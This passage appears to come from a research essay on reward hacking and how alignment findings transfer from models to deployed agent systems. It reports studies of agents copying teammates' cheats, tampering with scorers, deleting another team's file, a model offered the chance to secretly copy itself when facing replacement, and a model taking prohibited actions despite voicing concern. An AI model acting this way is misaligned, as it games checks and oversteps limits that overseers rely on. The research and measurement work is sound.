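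Both regressions predict the same choices, so a loss of 0.35 doesn't mean that a third of the choices changed. The size of the loss also depends partly on how finely the researchers group the predictions. Predictions of \$49 and \$51 count as the same if they fall in one group, but as different if the boundary is at \$50. The four main models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may be less sensitive to wording.

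Dong and colleagues argue that if each set of payoffs has one best way to act, a model whose behavior depends on the story can't be aligned in every version. But a consistent model isn't necessarily aligned, since it could keep all the money in every version of the Dictator game.

Researchers could use the same design to test the running theorem in a product. They would estimate the assistant's weights on thoroughness, clarity and accuracy from some users' requests, then predict how it divides its effort for other users. If weights estimated from the second group's own requests predict much better, the distortion index describes a set of prompts and not the model in general.

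Checking that the assistant still solves its tasks for new users isn't enough. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* that when the form of the input changed, models often kept their skill at a task while their safety behavior deteriorated sharply.

Changing the language might even reverse an effect. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten agents and varied how many had instructions to act ethically. With more such agents, an index of harmful group behavior fell by about 1.8 standard deviations in English but rose by about 0.8 in Japanese. A developer who tested only in English would have missed the increase. However, the evidence for the increase is fairly weak ($p = 0.038$), and the increase depended on the model. The experiment also changed the agents' prompts, not their training.

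### Describing a situation and acting in it

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model would behave. In one of the paper's examples, a model finds an email about its replacement by a new version. In the questionnaire, the model is told that it could secretly copy itself and is asked whether it would. A real agent would find the email among lunch plans, office chat and a fire safety policy, with no list of its options.

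An agent receives longer and messier inputs than a model answering a questionnaire, can take many more actions, and gets feedback over many steps. Its scaffold also affects how it plans and what it remembers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents. These experiments are direct evidence for their argument. Some of their other evidence shows only that tools and scaffolds make models more capable, and a more capable agent could still have the same priorities.

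They concede that the evidence is preliminary. Some questionnaires could still predict behavior well, but anyone who relies on one needs to show that it does. Researchers can check by giving a model the same situation twice, once as a question and once as a task with working tools.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young raise the same problem for training. In their standard forms, RLHF, DPO and Constitutional AI all train models mainly on comparisons of short text answers. If all three methods produce the same failure, this kind of data may be the cause. The shared failure would then be weak evidence about a method that trains agents on long tasks.

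### One scaffold, different effects

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, describe deployed behavior as a function of three things:

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

$M$ is the model, $S$ is the scaffold, and $C$ is the context, which includes the users, the task and human oversight. Two clinics could use the same model, but one might pass questions straight to it while the other requires it to ask about medications and allergies first. Testing the model alone can't show which clinic's system gives safer advice.

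To see how much scaffolds matter, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout the same questions under four system prompts. One prompt was plain, and another told the model to state its uncertainty and assumptions and to suggest ways to check the answer. Two raters, who didn't know which prompt produced each transcript, scored from 0 to 2 how well each answer helped the user verify it.

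| Model | Plain prompt | Verification prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 | +1.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 | −0.75 |

The average change of +0.28 describes none of the three models well. Each score comes from only 12 transcripts, so GPT-4o may respond a little, and the apparent harm to Llama could be chance. The contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is much harder to attribute to chance. However, the experiment measured help with checking answers, so it doesn't show how scaffolds affect reward hacking.

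Vishwarupe and colleagues also write that evidence about a model gives only an upper bound for claims about the deployed system. If they mean that a system can't do better than its model does with a plain prompt, Claude's results refute this. The "cannot" in their title also needs a qualification because, as with a transport formula, a finding about a model can carry over to a product if there is good evidence that the scaffold doesn't change the effect. Their results show that researchers can't simply assume the effect stays the same.

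In the running theorem, a scaffold can change both the effort budget and the set of qualities that are checked. Suppose a coding assistant's training never rewarded security, but its scaffold runs a security scanner and sends unsafe code back for correction. Users may get secure code even though the model neglects security without the scanner. To find out whether training caused the neglect, researchers have to test the model with and without the scanner.

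### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Another agent's work can also change what a model does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and Vaid varied its contents.

When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

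Most agents copied a cheat even when Vaid labeled it rejected, and nearly all did when it was labeled accepted. A defender of the theorem could argue that the agents are still following the evaluation, because an accepted cheat shows what it rewards, but then a rejected cheat should put them off. Seeing a cheat may also save an agent the work of inventing one. Under either explanation, an agent's training doesn't determine its cheating rate by itself.

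In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If these rates held everywhere, the overall cheating rate would be 6.2 percent in a network where 10 percent of agents had a cheating neighbor, and 35.6 percent in one where 80 percent did. An evaluator comparing two products could easily mistake a difference in how agents share their work for a difference in training.

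Copying also means that the agents in one network aren't independent. If the correlation within a network is 0.1, the factor $1+(m-1)\rho$ from the earlier sample-size calculation is 26.5 for 256 agents, so they provide about as much information as 10 independent agents. Evaluators therefore need to compare many separate networks.

### Reward hacking in production training environments

Most experiments on reward hacking use tasks built for the purpose. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic instead trained a model on coding environments the company had used in production. The model had already learned about ways to cheat from synthetic documents. When it cheated in more than 2 percent of attempts, its behavior also started to worsen on all six of the study's misalignment tests. For comparison, the researchers trained a model in the same environments while discouraging cheating.

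This is stronger evidence about real training than an experiment with invented tasks, because developers had used these environments. It doesn't show how often the problem arises in ordinary training, since the documents made it more likely. The study also supports a different claim from Wang and Huang's, whose theorem gives no reason to expect cheating on code to worsen behavior on unrelated tests.

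Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite this study's finding that standard RLHF made the misaligned model behave well in chat tests, but not when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only in chat would wrongly conclude that the last stage of training had solved the problem. If the same happened with a neglected quality such as accuracy, no single $\lambda$ could describe the model, because its priorities would be nearly correct in chat but still distorted in agentic work. To find out which stage caused or repaired the neglect, researchers need to test the model before and after each stage, both in chat and with tools.

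### What cheating rates in the field can show

Outside testers can compare finished products even when developers keep their training secret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 0.8 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the lowest rate and that Gemini 3.8 Flash's was 62.8 percent.

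This wide spread is compatible with the claim that some hacking must occur under every training method, because every model cheated at least occasionally and the theorem allows the problem to be any size. Suppose, very loosely, that a cheating rate corresponds to the share of effort that accuracy loses in the worked example. A $\lambda$ of about 0.002 would then give a rate of 0.8 percent, and a $\lambda$ of about 0.23 would give 62.8 percent. Since $\lambda$ can take any value in between, no set of positive rates could contradict the theorem, so the spread does little to support it.

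The averages also don't show whether a model hacks in many scenarios or only a few. A model could reach 0.8 percent by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If the evaluations in those 24 scenarios also had gaps, this would be evidence against the claim that gaps always lead to hacking. A model that averages 62.8 percent must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios. Researchers who want to test the theorem therefore need the rate for each scenario and a description of what that scenario's evaluation leaves out.

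Some of the scenarios resemble the theorem's setup. In one that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache and deleted a file that another team was still using. The task rewarded free space but didn't account for the other team's needs. But Gray Swan's overall rate also includes tampering with the scorer, so it doesn't show which qualities a model neglected.

The spread can't be attributed to differences in training method. Gray Swan doesn't report how developers trained the models, and Google's models alone cover most of the range, with 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates. These companies may be doing something that reduces cheating, but it could be their choice of data, training tasks, safeguards or something else.

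A larger comparison has the same limitation. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios that put them under pressure, often over several turns. Average scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66 out of 5, and models that did well on one kind of behavior tended to do well on others. This is consistent with the theorem, in which qualities compete for effort, because one model can have a larger budget or a smaller $\lambda$ than another and do better on everything, while both still neglect what their evaluations omit. Researchers have to change the evaluation for a single model to see the competition.

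Cheating rates also depend heavily on the tasks. In *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played board games against a computer and cheated less when they had a workable alternative. Harder tasks could therefore raise a model's cheating rate without any change in its training. Anthropic similarly warns that differences between models in its own audits may partly reflect a failure to find the situation most likely to make each one misbehave.

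Testers also define and detect cheating in different ways. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempted cheating in 12.6 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on cybersecurity tests and 7.8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's. AISI counts actions as cheating if they are outside the permitted scope or break an explicit rule. It calls its rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol expressed concern about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain those cases.

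*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable hacks into its tasks, so a program can detect when a model has used one without relying on a monitor's judgment. This makes counts of hacks more comparable, although a model might find a hack that nobody planted.

Users' reports are even harder to turn into rates, because nobody knows how many sessions they represent. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, and an automatic classifier labeled 217 of them as reward hacking. The rate would be about 0.02 percent if those 217 came from a million sessions, and a thousand times lower if they came from a billion. The reports can still suggest which failures to test for.

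Any of these rates can become outdated when a developer updates a model or its scaffold. When cheating is rare, detecting a change takes many runs. Evaluators need about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent, by the earlier formula for independent outputs. They also need continued access to the old version so they can run both on the same tasks with the same scaffold.

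### What developers would have to provide

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a short reporting template for claims about alignment. Developers would report the kind of system the claim covers, the training method and test results, the results from interactions with users, the scaffold, the context of use and the configurations that the evidence supports. They may answer "not measured". The template would expose many overly broad claims, but an entry such as "RLHF" is too vague to test the theorem, because two developers can both use RLHF and reward different qualities.

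| Part of the system | What to disclose | What evaluators should be able to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Training stages | Order, length and source of data | The method used in one stage, starting from the same saved model |
| Grading | Which qualities each grader scores and how it combines them | Whether one stage rewards a particular quality |
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools, token limits and automatic checks | The token limit, and whether each check is on |
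| Other agents | What agents can see of each other's work | Whether an agent sees earlier submissions |
| Updates | Dates and what changed | Which version handles a task |

Disclosure would help outsiders judge whether the theorem's assumptions are plausible, for instance whether the assistant regularly reaches its token limit. Disclosure alone wouldn't show what caused a difference between two products, because developers change many things at once. To find the cause, someone has to change one part and keep the rest the same.

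A developer could allow this test without releasing its model. It could save the coding assistant just before the last reinforcement learning stage, then finish training it in two ways, rewarding security in one branch and ignoring it in the other. Outside evaluators would get access to both branches under neutral names, choose the tasks and have experts check the code for security flaws. They should also test the saved model, because comparing it with the branch that ignored security would show whether the last stage made security worse or only failed to improve it.

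### Wording a claim to match the evidence

Suppose the developer repeats the last stage six times in each branch. The evaluators use coding tasks from English-speaking users and turn off the scaffold's security scanner. On average, 6 percent of code changes have a security flaw when training rewarded security, and 9 percent do when it didn't. Within each branch, the rates of the six runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference of 3 points then has a standard error of

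$$1.5\sqrt{\frac{2}{6}} \approx 0.87$$

points, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 5 points.

It would be tempting to announce that AI models neglect whatever their evaluation leaves out, whichever method trains them. The experiment supports a much narrower claim:

> For this version of the coding assistant, leaving security out of the grading in the last reinforcement learning stage raised the share of code changes with a security flaw by about 3 percentage points (95 percent interval 1 to 5). The tasks came from English-speaking users, and the scaffold's security scanner was off.

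To drop the condition about the scanner, the evaluators would have to repeat the test with the scanner on, since it might catch most of the extra flaws. To replace "the last reinforcement learning stage" with "training", they would need similar results from a DPO stage and a constitutional one. To replace "security" with "whatever the evaluation leaves out", they would have to omit several other qualities, choosing them before seeing any results. To attribute the extra flaws to a fixed effort budget, they would have to show that the assistant was reaching its token limit and that rewarding security took effort away from something else.
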